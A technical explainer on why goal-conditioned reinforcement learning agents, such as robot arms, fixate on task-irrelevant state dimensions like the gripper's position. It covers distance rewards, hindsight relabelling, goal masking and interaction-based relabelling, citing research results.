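# Why goal-conditioned reinforcement learning agents fixate on task-irrelevant state dimensions, and when this is goal misgeneralisation

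## Goals, states and rewards in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and training adjusts it to collect more reward over time. Ordinarily the reward encodes a single task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy for many tasks by giving the agent a goal along with the state, usually a description of the desired final state. Researchers use it mostly for navigation and for robot arms that move objects.

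Goal-conditioned agents sometimes learn to control the wrong part of the state. Suppose a robot arm's goal is a state in which a block lies at the far corner of a table with the gripper above it. The arm may move its gripper to that corner and stop, without moving the block. Several faults in training can cause this behaviour. Only one of them might count as goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy that did well in training still acts competently after conditions change, but towards an unintended goal.

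### States, goals and the goal map

At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a and gets a reward r. Its return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s under its policy, and Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, these functions also take the goal g as an input, so the policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g, and the value functions become V(s, g) and Q(s, a, g).

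The simplest reward is 1 when the agent is at the goal and 0 otherwise, written 1[s = g]. Researchers call it sparse because it is 0 at almost every step. If the agent can collect the 1 only once, the optimal value can be written as V*(s, g) = γᵈ. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) uses this form to define the temporal distance d, which in an environment without randomness is the number of steps on the shortest path from s to g. With γ = 0.99, the value is about 0.90 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.61 for a goal 50 steps away, so maximising value means arriving as early as possible. Many implementations instead give a reward of −1 per step until arrival and 0 afterwards, which ranks policies in the same order.

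The condition s = g is too strict for most tasks. Somebody who wants a block in the corner rarely cares where the robot arm ends up. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) therefore uses a function m from states to goals, the goal map, which extracts the part of the state that matters. In its simplest example, the state is a point (x, y), the goal is a value of x, and m((x, y)) = x. When the goal is a full state, m is the identity. The sparse reward becomes 1[m(s) = g], where g is the desired goal, which the agent was given, and m(s) is the achieved goal, computed from the state the agent reached. Real-valued positions almost never match exactly, so in practice the reward allows a tolerance ε. *ACDC* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual form, in which the reward is 0 if the distance ‖m(s) − g‖ is at most ε and −1 otherwise.

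Choosing m amounts to choosing the task. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a goal as a constraint on states, which can specify a single point, as a goal image does, or a whole region. It also separates two things that give a goal its meaning: the goal-achievement function, which determines what counts as reaching the goal, and the policy, which determines what the agent does when given the goal. The policy is not guaranteed to agree with the goal-achievement function.

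Sparse rewards accurately reflect whether the agent has reached its goal, but they are hard to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which the state is n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 until every bit matches the target. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved this only up to 13 bits. They raised the limit to 50 bits with hindsight relabelling, which trains the agent on a past attempt as if a state it reached had been the goal.

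The older remedy is a distance reward, which increases as the agent gets closer to the goal. In *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020) give two versions: −‖s − g‖, which uses the distance between full states, and −‖m(s) − g‖, which uses a goal map m to compare only the relevant parts. They recommend the second whenever the aim is only to bring part of the state, such as an object's position, to a target.

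### An arm, a block and two tasks

In a simple example, a robot arm has to move a block across a table. The arm's end-effector (its working end) is a gripper at position p, and the block is at position b. If we ignore joint angles, velocities and the opening of the fingers, the state is s = (p, b). The block starts at b₀, near the left edge of the table, and someone wants it at b*, near the right edge.

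We can express this wish to the agent as either the block's target position alone, with g = b* and m(s) = b, or a complete state, with g = (p*, b*) and m as the identity. A complete state must include a value for p*, even if nobody has thought about it. If the goal comes from a photograph or a recording, p* is wherever the gripper happened to be at that moment.

| How the episode ends | Goal is the full state (p*, b*) | Goal is the block's position b* |
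|---|---|---|
| Gripper at p*, block at b* | success | success |
| Gripper elsewhere, block at b* | failure | success |
| Gripper at p*, block still at b₀ | failure | failure |

An arm that delivers the block to b* and then withdraws completes the block task but fails the full-state task. If the block is already at b* when the episode begins, the block task is complete before the arm moves, but the full-state task still requires the arm to reach p*. The last row changes when the reward is a negative distance. Parking the arm at p* then increases the reward under −‖s − g‖, because it closes one of the two gaps, but doesn't change the reward under −‖m(s) − g‖.

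Benchmarks mix the full-state task and the block task. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of tasks for agents that learn from recorded data, defines a goal as a full state so that nobody has to specify which part of the state matters and the agent can train on unlabelled recordings. But it scores the manipulation tasks only on the objects, ignoring the arm's pose. In the single-cube task, a state has 28 numbers, and success depends only on the three that give the cube's position, not on its orientation. The agent therefore trains on the full-state task but is scored on the block task. OGBench also has "oracle" variants, whose goals contain only the information that decides success, but Park and colleagues published no separate scores for them.

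The success criterion affects how often random actions succeed. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) tested planners that search for actions inside a learned model of the world. One task was PushT, a two-dimensional task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. Success there requires the combined position error of pusher and block to be under 20 pixels and the block's angle to be within about 20 degrees of the target. In the OGBench cube task, the cube must be within 4 cm of its target, but the arm can be anywhere. Random actions succeed 2% of the time in PushT and 48% of the time in the cube task. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute the high cube figure to the free arm pose and call it a known limitation of the evaluation.

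PushT and the cube task differ in many other ways, so that comparison alone would not show much. Better evidence comes from *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which corrects its cube scores for the success rate of an agent that does nothing. The raw and corrected scores together imply that doing nothing succeeds in about 56% of episodes when the goal is 25 steps ahead, and in about 45% when it is 100 steps ahead. In those episodes the cube must have been close enough to its target from the start. At 25 steps, with one of the world models, the correction lowers one planner's score from 56.7% to 1.6%, while the paper's own method only drops from 92.7% to 83.4%. A respectable success rate on this task is therefore weak evidence that an agent can control the cube.

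### Irrelevant as an end, necessary as a means

A task-irrelevant dimension is a state variable whose final value does not affect whether the intended task is done. For example, the gripper's position is task-irrelevant when the task is to put the block at b*. If an agent fixates on its gripper, removing the gripper from its observations does not solve the problem.

Suppose a robot arm has to move a block to a target on the block's right. With the block and target in the same places, the arm should push if its gripper is to the left of the block, but if the gripper is to the right, it has to go round the block first, because pushing now would send the block the wrong way. A policy that receives only the positions of the block and target gets the same input in both states and has to respond the same way, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. The value function V(s, g) depends on where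 the gripper is now, but not on where it finishes.

The designers of the early robot experiments gave the policy more information than the goal map returns. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, the goal map returns only the object's position, while the policy receives the gripper's absolute position, the object's position relative to the gripper, the target's position and the distance between the fingers. *Maximum Entropy-Regularized Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2019) splits the state that the policy receives into an achieved-goal part, which holds the object's position and orientation, and a context part, which holds the rest.

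Andrychowicz and colleagues trained agents with hindsight relabelling, including the gripper in the observations but not in the goal. The agents learned to push and to pick and place objects almost perfectly. Observing the gripper is therefore not enough to make an agent fixate on it, so the fixation must come from the goal, the reward, or the situations the agent trains on.

### Controllable, exogenous and correlated dimensions

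Irrelevant dimensions do different kinds of damage depending on what the agent can do about them.

The agent can set the gripper's final position accurately, usually long before it can do anything useful with the block, because moving the gripper takes only a few motor commands, while moving the block also requires well-placed contact. If the goal signal gives any credit for the gripper's position, that credit is the easiest to earn.

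Background noise, such as flickering light or people walking past behind the table, is exogenous, meaning that the agent's actions cannot influence it. A goal image captures one moment of this noise, which no policy can recreate. An agent can hardly pursue the noise as it might pursue a gripper position, but the noise makes it harder to compare the current state with the goal. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park and colleagues want a description of the goal that leaves out this information. But they treat the true poses of both the arm and the objects as part of the underlying state, so a method that filters out noise perfectly can still leave the gripper in the goal.

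Other dimensions are correlated with the goal in training. For example, every target in the training episodes might lie on a red mat, or the gripper might always finish right beside the block because that is how a push ends. Correlation is a property of the training situations rather than of the variable itself, so it can involve dimensions the agent controls, such as the gripper's final position, and ones it doesn't, such as a feature of the background. The correlation can seem harmless or even helpful during training, but it matters once the situations change. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (2022) includes such a change in its problem statement by drawing training and test goals from different distributions.

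### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the episode is over, the gripper is at the target and the block has not moved. Three different histories could lie behind this.

*A wrong goal signal.* The reward gives credit for a dimension on which the task does not depend. In the arm example, a full-state distance reward pays the arm for bringing its gripper to p*, and in a short episode parking there can pay better than leaving again to fetch the block. (Given enough time and skill, the best policy for the full-state goal would move the block as well. The fault lies in what the signal pays for half the job.)

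Even when the reward is for the right thing, training can get stuck on the easy dimension, so the agent never learns the rest of the task. In the arm example, the reward depends only on the block, but the arm learns to move its gripper around the table and never learns to push.

A policy can succeed in training and then, when the situation changes, competently pursue a proxy, meaning a target that coincided with the intended one during training. In the arm example, the block starts every training episode between the gripper's fingers, so moving the gripper to the target also moves the block there. When the block later starts on the table, the arm moves the empty gripper to the target.

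Both of the last two are plausible. When Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced their sparse reward with one based on the object's distance from its target, their agents solved none of the tasks, and some learned not to touch the box at all. They thought the likely reason was that a clumsy push in the wrong direction lowers the reward, so an agent that cannot yet push well does better to leave the box alone. The goal map was correct in those experiments. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, ran into a related problem on a task whose goal is the position of a puck. Early in training the arm usually misses the puck, so hindsight relabelling produces almost only trivial successes.

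Andrychowicz and colleagues began half of their pick-and-place training episodes with the box already in the gripper, because at first they could not train the task otherwise. In the other half, the arm still had to pick the box up. If every episode had begun with the box grasped, "bring the box to the target" and "bring the gripper to the target" would have been indistinguishable during training.

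These histories look the same in the final picture, but their training records often differ. An arm that parks because its reward signal was wrong scores well on that reward but badly on the task. An arm that got stuck scores badly on both, and better exploration or an easier sequence of tasks might help. An arm that always started with the block in its fingers scores perfectly on both during training, and the fault appears only when the block starts on the table.

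## Distance rewards that an agent can raise without moving the object

Parking the gripper at p* raises the reward −‖s − g‖ even though the block stays put. Whether parking is also the best the arm can do depends on the details of the reward. They are easiest to see with the squared distance, which is a plain sum with one term per dimension:

r = −‖s − g‖² = −(s₁ − g₁)² − (s₂ − g₂)² − … − (sₙ − gₙ)²

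This sum does not distinguish the block's terms, which matter for the task, from the others, and small errors in the other terms can offset a large error in the block's position.

Units matter, to begin with. Recording a coordinate in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its term by 10,000. The number of coordinates matters too. In OGBench's single-cube task, where only three numbers out of 28 count, those three would make up about 11% of the squared error if every number were equally far from its goal value. In one of the benchmark's navigation tasks, where a simulated humanoid walks through a maze, the full goal has 69 numbers and only the two that locate the humanoid count, according to *Transitive RL* (2025). (OGBench's agents don't train on this reward, but the counts give an idea of how small the relevant part of a state can be.)

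The gripper is also easier to control than the block. Early in training, the arm moves more or less at random and seldom touches the block, so nearly all the variation in reward comes from the gripper, and the agent learns about the gripper first.

### A gripper and a block on a line

Suppose the gripper and the block are points on a line, with the gripper at 0 and the block at 4. The goal is to have the gripper at −3 and the block at 6. The gripper moves one unit per step and can push the block to the right but can't pull it back. After each move, the agent's reward is minus the sum of the two squared errors. This sum starts at 3² + 2² = 13.

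If the gripper goes straight to −3, the error falls to 8, then 5, then 4, and stays at 4 with the block untouched. If it pushes the block first, it has to move away from its own target, and the error climbs to 20, 29, 40, 53, 65 and then 81, when the block reaches 6 and the gripper is nine units from its target. Nine moves to the left then bring the error down to 0. The fourteenth move is the first on which the agent gets a higher reward than it would have by staying at −3.

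The agent can also compromise by pushing the block one unit, to 5, and then going back. The error then settles at 1. The table gives the return of each plan for three discount factors.

| Plan | Final error | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.992 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park at −3, leave the block at 4 | 4 | −405 | −505 | −805 |
| Push the block to 5, then go to −3 | 1 | −428 | −456 | −535 |
| Push the block to 6, then go to −3 | 0 | −468 | −472 | −480 |

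With a discount factor of 0.99, a common choice, the best possible policy leaves the block alone. More training or better exploration would not help, because the agent is already maximising its reward. At 0.995, the lasting error of 4 weighs more heavily, and pushing the block all the way becomes better than leaving it alone. Between these values, the best policy pushes the block only halfway. Short episodes have the same effect as heavy discounting. Even without discounting, leaving the block alone is the best plan in every episode of up to 112 moves.

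These results are sensitive to how the state is recorded. If the block's term counts double, pushing the block all the way becomes the best plan even at 0.99, and recording the block's position in units about 30% smaller is enough to double that term. If the gripper's coordinate appears in the state twice, as it might when each of two fingers has its own entry, parking becomes the best plan again at 0.995.

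Even where pushing is the best plan, the agent still has to find it. Its first move to the left reduces the error from 13 to 8, while its first move to the right raises it to 20. Once it has parked, every step towards the block lowers its reward, and it recovers the loss only if it pushes the block and comes back. Parking is then a local optimum: no small change to the policy improves it, although a very different policy does better. So the same parked gripper can result from a faulty goal signal at 0.99 and from training that got stuck at 0.995.

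The squared distance is also a poor measure of how many moves away the goal is. The goal is 15 moves from the start and 18 from the parked position, so parking would not increase a reward based on temporal distance. Researchers have used temporal distance both to represent goals and to discover skills.

### Rewarding the block alone

If the reward is instead −(b − 6)², with no term for the gripper, parking returns −400 at a discount factor of 0.99. Pushing earns −4 on each of the first four moves, −1 on the fifth and 0 afterwards, for a return of about −16.7. Pushing earns at least as much as parking at every step, so it has the higher return at every discount factor.

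This removes the bad optimum, but it doesn't make the task easy to learn. The reward is −4 during the first four moves whichever way the gripper goes, so an agent exploring at random gets no signal to approach the block. The gripper also can't undo an overshoot, and pushing the block beyond 8 leaves it in a worse position than not touching it at all. Andrychowicz and colleagues used an object-only reward of this kind, and some of their agents learned to leave the box alone.

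An agent can also move the right object and still raise the reward without doing the task, if the reward measures the wrong feature of that object. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one block on another, with a reward that depended on the height of the first block's underside. The agent flipped the block over, which raised its underside without stacking it.

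### Evidence from robot experiments

An early hint that full-state rewards cause trouble comes from a robot that learned from camera images. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a network to compress each image into a short vector, and rewarded the agent for bringing the current image's vector close to the goal image's. They compared it with an "oracle" agent that observed the true positions and was rewarded based on them. The oracle did about as well or better on most tasks, but on a task with two pucks, the image-based agent finished closer to the goal. Nair and colleagues thought this was likely due to local minima in the state-based reward.

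The explanation fits the example on the line. The goal in that task covered the end-effector and both pucks, and the discount factor was 0.99. But Nair and colleagues made the remark in passing, did not test it, and did not say what the minima were. The arm was also visible in the goal images, so the image-based agent still had to match it. At most, its learned distance weighted the arm and the pucks more helpfully. The same experiments give a better-tested example of how much weights matter. When Nair and colleagues scaled each dimension of the compressed vector by the precision with which the network encoded it, the agent learned much worse than with the plain distance. They suspected that dimensions with very small variance produced enormous rewards.

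*Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021) provides much more direct evidence. A simulated arm had to rearrange several pucks on a table and also finish at a target position itself. One baseline used soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, with hindsight relabelling and trained on the whole goal at once. It learned only to bring the arm to its target. On the pucks alone, it did about as well as a policy that never moves. With six objects of different shapes, it again solved only the arm's part.

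The earlier experiments on which that study built suggest that this fixation is better explained by the difficulty of moving the pucks than by their share of the reward. Zadaianchuk and colleagues found that the same kind of baseline coped with two pucks but failed to rearrange any when there were three or four, despite more than 500 tuning runs. If the arm and each puck have two coordinates, the pucks' share of the coordinates rises from two thirds with two pucks to four fifths with four. An agent that simply followed the larger share of the reward should therefore have focused more on the pucks as their number grew, but this one focused less. More pucks mean more arrangements to learn and more chances to knock one puck while pushing another, while the arm's own target stays as easy as before. This points more to training getting stuck than to a reward whose best policy leaves the pucks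 alone, though nobody computed the best policy for these tasks.

Neither study compared full-state goals with object-only goals while holding everything else fixed. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026) did so in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*. They trained five learning algorithms on five manipulation tasks from OGBench, where Park and colleagues had given agents a full state as the goal but scored them only on the objects. For each algorithm, the data stayed the same and only the definition of reaching a goal changed. On average, agents succeeded in 24.5% of attempts with full-state goals and 60.6% when the goals held only the coordinates that decide success.

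The control experiment used mazes in which the agent is a point, so the state contains almost nothing besides the task-relevant position. The success rate was 47.2% with full-state goals and 47.6% with task-only goals. The gap in the manipulation tasks is therefore unlikely to come from a general advantage of shorter goals.

They also examined an agent that had learned to estimate how many steps remained until the goal. In an episode where the cube reached its target, the full-state version's estimate stayed near its maximum throughout, because the gripper, the velocities and the cube's orientation still didn't match the goal. An agent that relies on this estimate can hardly tell whether a push helped. The object-only version's estimate fell as the cube approached its target.

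The agents in this comparison learned from recorded data, and where they used a reward, it depended on whether a state matched the goal rather than on a distance. The results therefore measure how much full-state goals hurt performance in general, and provide little evidence of how often the local optimum on the line occurs in practice. Full-state goals also do not always hurt performance. On one single-cube task, with one of the five algorithms, full-state and object-only agents both succeeded almost every time.

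### One object at a time

The obvious fix is to leave the arm out of the goal, but then someone has to know which coordinates belong to the arm and which to the object. Leaving the arm out can also conflict with the learning method. *Transitive RL* relies on the fact that the distance from one state to another cannot exceed the distance via a third, so its goals must be full states. To handle goals that omit the arm, it first trains a value function on full-state goals, then trains a second value function on the shorter goals to imitate the first.

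SMORL, which Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested against the failing baseline, keeps every part of the goal but never adds their distances into one reward. Each training goal specifies a position for one entity, and the reward is minus the entity's distance from that position. At test time, SMORL splits the complete goal into one goal per entity and cycles through them until all are solved. On the line, the agent would train on "block at 6" and "gripper at −3" separately, so no reward would include the total error of 81. Given the true positions, SMORL rearranged three and four pucks where the baseline had moved none.

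SMORL assumes that the agent can achieve these goals independently. In manipulation it can't, because the arm has to leave its own target to push a puck, and moving one puck may displace another. SMORL attempts the goals without accounting for these conflicts, so it can undo goals it has already achieved.

Zadaianchuk and colleagues designed SRICS, its successor, to deal with that. SRICS first lets the arm move at random and fits a model that predicts each entity's motion from the others, with a penalty for unnecessary links. The links form a graph that leads from the motor commands to the arm and from the arm to the pucks. The reward for moving entity i is

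rᵢ = −‖sᵢ − gᵢ‖ + α(selᵢ − 1)

with α = 0.25. Until the entity reaches its target, the selectivity selᵢ is the distance that it moved in the last step, divided by the total distance moved by everything except the entities the arm needs in order to move it. If the agent moves a puck and disturbs nothing else, selᵢ is 1 and the second term vanishes. If it drags another puck along, selᵢ falls. The arm lies on the path from the commands to the puck, so its own movement costs nothing.

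SRICS also uses the graph to set the order, tackling the entities furthest from the motor commands first and the arm last. On the line, the agent would push the block to 6 and then return to −3. SRICS clearly beat SMORL. Its results were significantly worse without the selectivity term, both when the order was kept and when it was randomised.

All this depends on the graph. If the arm rarely touched a puck during the random phase, the model might not learn the link between them, and the arm's approach would then count as a disturbance in the reward. The ordering also guarantees compatible goals only if the graph has no loops. In these experiments the agent received each entity's coordinates, so it did not have to find them in an image.

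Locating objects from images gives the agent another way to raise its reward without moving them. The image-based version of SMORL at first followed each object with a tracker that assumed two objects could not be in the same place, although they can overlap in a flat image. The agent learned to hold the arm directly above a puck until the tracker mistook the arm for the puck, and then moved only the arm to the target. This earned the reward even though the reward had no term for the gripper. Zadaianchuk and colleagues replaced the tracker with one that recognised objects by their appearance, but the image-based agent still performed much worse than an agent given the true positions when rearranging two pucks.

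### Masking parts of the goal

A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one for each coordinate of the goal, in which a zero marks a coordinate to ignore. Eppe, Magg and Wermter (2018) implemented masking in *Curriculum goal masking for continuous deep reinforcement learning* by overwriting each ignored coordinate of the goal with its current value, so that the coordinate always counts as achieved. On the line, masking the gripper turns the goal (−3, 6) into (p, 6). The gripper's term is then zero wherever the gripper goes, which leaves exactly the block-only reward.

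Eppe and colleagues used masks to build a curriculum, an order of training tasks that suits the agent's current ability. Their goals were target positions for a block, and their masks hid one or more of its three coordinates. Hiding the height, for example, turns a pick-and-place task into a sliding task. They estimated how likely the agent was to succeed under each mask and preferred masks with a chosen success rate. Rates between 10% and 40% gave the best results.

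On the pick-and-place task with hindsight relabelling, the median run never learned to reach the target without masks, but learned to after about 20 epochs (rounds of training) with them. Without hindsight relabelling, the median run took about 170 epochs with masks and was still failing completely after 300 without them. On the simpler pushing task, masks made the agent with hindsight relabelling slightly worse. The pick-and-place results show that ignoring the hard coordinates for a while can help an agent past a stage where it would otherwise get stuck. They don't show that masks cure a fixation on the arm, since the arm was never part of the goal.

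The method also assumes that success on each coordinate is independent, so it multiplies the separate success rates. Eppe and colleagues found that the real success rates during training were well below these estimates for every mask that kept the height. They blamed the random actions added for exploration, and accepted the assumption because the estimates and the real rates rose and fell together. The assumption would be harder to defend for an arm and a block, because the gripper's position determines whether the block moves.

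Vélez García and colleagues went further and made the mask an input to the policy. Their method pairs each goal with a random mask during training, and afterwards the user supplies the mask along with the goal. In the OGBench manipulation tasks, this raised the success rate from 24.5% to 55.0%, close to the 60.6% of agents trained only on the coordinates that matter for the task, even though their training did not specify which coordinates those were.

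One trained agent could also switch between tasks, such as placing the cube or moving the end-effector to a given position. It still had trouble when the mask included both the cube's position and its orientation. The method needs a state whose coordinates have separate meanings, which raw images don't provide. The user must also choose which coordinates to include, and can get this wrong as easily as a designer choosing which coordinates to reward.

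### Marking the object in the camera image

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used a different kind of mask, a black-and-white image that marks where the target object appears in the view of a camera near the gripper. An object detector redraws the mask at every step, and the agent receives it together with the colour image. The goal therefore contains no gripper position or other coordinates.

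In simulation, agents with these masks brought the end-effector within 10 cm of the target object in 99.9% of trials, including trials with objects they had never seen. Agents that received the object's true three-dimensional position did so in just under 99% of trials, so the choice between masks and positions hardly matters for reaching.

The methods differed much more clearly at picking up objects. With masks as both goal and reward, nine of eleven training runs achieved a success rate above 90%. With the three-dimensional position as the goal and a reward for closeness between gripper and object, only two did. In the failed runs, the agents got stuck on the easy part of the reward, hovering near the object without grasping it. Completing the task would have given them a higher reward, because the first touch with both fingers earned a bonus of 10 and lifting the object earned more.

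The mask alone does not explain the difference. The successful agents received the mask reward only when the object appeared between the gripper's fingers, so the designers had built knowledge of a good grasp into the reward. Still, the mask itself seems to have helped, because agents that combined masks with the ordinary distance reward also did better than those with three-dimensional positions.

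The basic mask reward has the same weakness as the distance rewards it replaces, because the arm can raise it just by moving closer to the object. The reward grows with the share of the image that the object fills, from about 0.46 when the mask covers 10% of the image to about 0.99 when it covers half. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that the mask by itself provides a reaching skill, and they needed separate rewards for touching and lifting to get anything more. A mask of this kind also identifies which object to approach but not where to put it, so it could not specify the task of moving a block to b*.

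The reward also depends on the detector's accuracy. A real arm trained from scratch with a detector called Detic learned to reach its targets within 60,000 steps. Another detector, Grounding DINO, often marked objects that weren't there, and the arm trained with it moved toward these false detections and failed to reach the real objects.

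## Hindsight relabelling when the object never moves

A sparse reward for the block's position avoids the problems of distance rewards, but an untrained arm almost never receives it. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues designed for this problem, is still the most common form of relabelling, according to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026). It works well when the arm's failed attempts at least move the block. If the block stays still, most of the relabelled data is for a task that required no action.

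### Relabelling step by step

Suppose the arm tries to bring the block from b₀ to b* and fails. The algorithm then does four things:

1. It stores the trajectory in a memory called the replay buffer, as a list of transitions (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁) together with the goal g = b*. The reward is −1 at every step, because the block never arrived.
2. It picks a state that the trajectory reached and applies the goal map to get a new goal, g′. In the simplest version g′ = m(s_T), the place where the block lay at the end.
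3. It recomputes every reward as if g′ had been the goal all along, and stores this second copy too.
4. It draws a random batch from the buffer and moves each Q(sₜ, aₜ, g) towards rₜ + γ max Q(sₜ₊₁, a, g), where the maximum is over the next action a. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher Q.

Swapping the goal is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do to the block. If the arm pushed the block to a spot 10 cm short of b*, the trajectory still shows how to push it to that spot. The method assumes a two-valued reward and a known goal map, and the block task has both.

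Andrychowicz and colleagues got their best results with four or eight relabelled copies of each transition, taking each new goal from a random later state in the same episode. With four copies, 80% of the training data is relabelled. With more than eight, performance fell, because too little of the data still had its original goal.

### What a miss teaches

If the gripper never touches the block, then m(sₜ) = b₀ at every step. Whichever state the algorithm picks, the relabelled goal is b₀, and the block is already there. Every action therefore gets the highest possible reward, 0, whether it moved the gripper towards the block, away from it or not at all.

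Suppose the arm misses the block in 95% of episodes and the algorithm relabels 80% of the batch. The batch then looks like this:

| Goal | Did the arm touch the block? | Share of the batch | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled | no | 76% | 0 for every action |
| Relabelled | yes | 4% | −1 until the block arrives, then 0 |
| Original | no | 19% | −1 for every action |
| Original | yes | 1% | nearly always −1 |

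Even the 4% is an overestimate, since it includes transitions in which the block had already arrived. The 95% miss rate is only illustrative, but it isn't extreme. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that in many of their simulated tasks, interactions between objects occur in only 0.01% to 0.5% of the data. If those are shares of time steps, a 100-step episode has at most a 50% chance of containing an interaction at the high end of that range, and at most a 1% chance at the low end.

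None of the relabelled rewards is wrong, because when the block is at b₀ and the goal is b₀, the agent should leave the block alone. But the agent may never face that task. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded every starting position in which the object was already at its target.

The relabelled misses also don't help the policy choose between actions. With a reward of −1 per step and a discount factor of 0.98, as in those experiments, values run from −50 (the block never arrives) to 0 (it is already there and stays). A relabelled miss gives every action a value of 0, however long training lasts. Misses with their original goals are uninformative at first too, but they become useful once the agent has learned something about pushing, because moves that bring the gripper to the block then lead to states with higher values.

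Researchers disagree about whether the relabelled misses do any harm beyond taking up space. Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation*, hold that relabelling has no effect in episodes where the object stays put. Manela and Biess (2019), in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization*, argue that such episodes mislead the agent. A neural network uses the same parameters for all goals, so training it to output 0 whenever the goal is b₀ can also raise its estimates for other goals. This could not happen in a lookup table, where b₀ and b* would have separate entries.

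Manela and Biess tested this on three simulated tasks in which a hand or a robot arm picks up a ball and throws it at a target. Their filter deletes a relabelled transition if the object was already at the new goal before the action. Over 15 runs, ordinary relabelling had a success rate near zero on all three tasks, and the filter raised it on each. The filter helped less in the task where the ball was easiest to reach, as one would expect if the problem was the agent failing to reach the ball.

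Those success rates alone don't settle the disagreement, since deleting useless data also leaves more room for useful data. The agents' value estimates are better evidence of harm. In nearly every comparison, the agents without the filter estimated a higher return from the starting state than the filtered agents did, although they performed worse.

Ordinary relabelling sometimes works, as in Andrychowicz and colleagues' pushing experiments. There, the box started somewhere in a 30 cm square centred under the gripper, so an untrained arm probably bumped into it fairly often. When relabelling fails, the goal map and rewards are correct, but training never gets past the easy part of the task.

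Relabelling with full states, by contrast, produces goals that the arm must act to reach, but they can teach it only how to move the gripper. After a miss, the new goal is the gripper's later position together with b₀. Vélez García and colleagues trained full-state agents on manipulation tasks, and the agents' relabelled goals were of this kind whenever the recorded object stayed still.

### Wrong goals and wrong behaviour

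Manela and Biess's filter works when the object never moves, but not when it moves without the agent touching it. In Chuck and colleagues' air-hockey task, a paddle has to strike a puck to a target on the upper half of the table, while gravity pulls the puck down towards the paddle's end of the table. The episode ends when the puck reaches the bottom edge. If the paddle misses, the relabelled goal is the point on the edge where the puck landed. The puck was not at that point earlier, so the filter keeps most of the trajectory, and relabelling rewards the agent for missing the puck.

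Chuck and colleagues distinguish two mismatches between relabelled data and the real task. The first is in the goals. Early in training, the object often reaches positions that no one would set as a goal, such as the bottom edge in the air-hockey task, where no real target lies. The second is in the behaviour that earns reward. The agent can earn reward for a relabelled goal by keeping out of the puck's way, but it has to strike the puck to reach a real target.

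Either mismatch can occur without the other. An arm that always nudges the block slightly to the left when all the targets are on the right produces the wrong goals, but pushing is still the right kind of behaviour. The reverse can happen in the rotating-table task from *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021). The table can carry an object to a plausible target while the arm does nothing, and relabelling then rewards doing nothing.

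### Did the arm move the object?

Chuck and colleagues' remedy, HInt (Hindsight Relabeling using Interactions), relabels a trajectory only if the agent's actions affected the object. To decide this, they use a test that they call the null counterfactual. The gripper interacts with the block during a transition if the block's next state, b′, would have had a different probability without the gripper:

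p(b′ | s) ≠ p(b′ | s without the gripper)

If the gripper passes 10 cm from the block, removing the gripper wouldn't change the block's motion, so there is no interaction. Pushing the block is an interaction, because the observed movement would be very unlikely without the gripper. Holding the block in the air also counts, because the block would fall without the gripper.

Chuck and colleagues can't remove the gripper from a recorded episode, so they train a model that predicts each object's next state with any of the other objects masked out. They count an interaction when log p(b′ | s) − log p(b′ | s without the gripper) exceeds a threshold. Ideally, the model would learn from episodes in which some objects were absent. In the robot and physics tasks, they simulate such absences using a simpler model that predicts an object's next state from its own current state alone. Where this prediction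 is good, the other objects probably had no influence, so they can be masked at random during training. Chuck and colleagues also oversample likely interactions to about 20% of the training data, because interactions are rare and the model could otherwise do well by ignoring them.

Something other than the arm may have hit the block, so HInt checks whether the agent's actions led to the interaction. It builds a graph with a node for each object at each time step and an arrow wherever one thing influenced another. If a motor command moves the gripper at one step and the gripper pushes the block at the next, a path leads from the action to the block. No such path leads to a puck that slides down the table untouched. HInt takes new goals only from time steps at which a path from an action has reached the object. It doesn't relabel trajectories without such a path, but the agent still trains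 on them with their original goals.

In the example above, a perfect filter would remove the 76%. If nothing replaced it, relabelled episodes with contact would make up about 17% of the batch, up from 4%.

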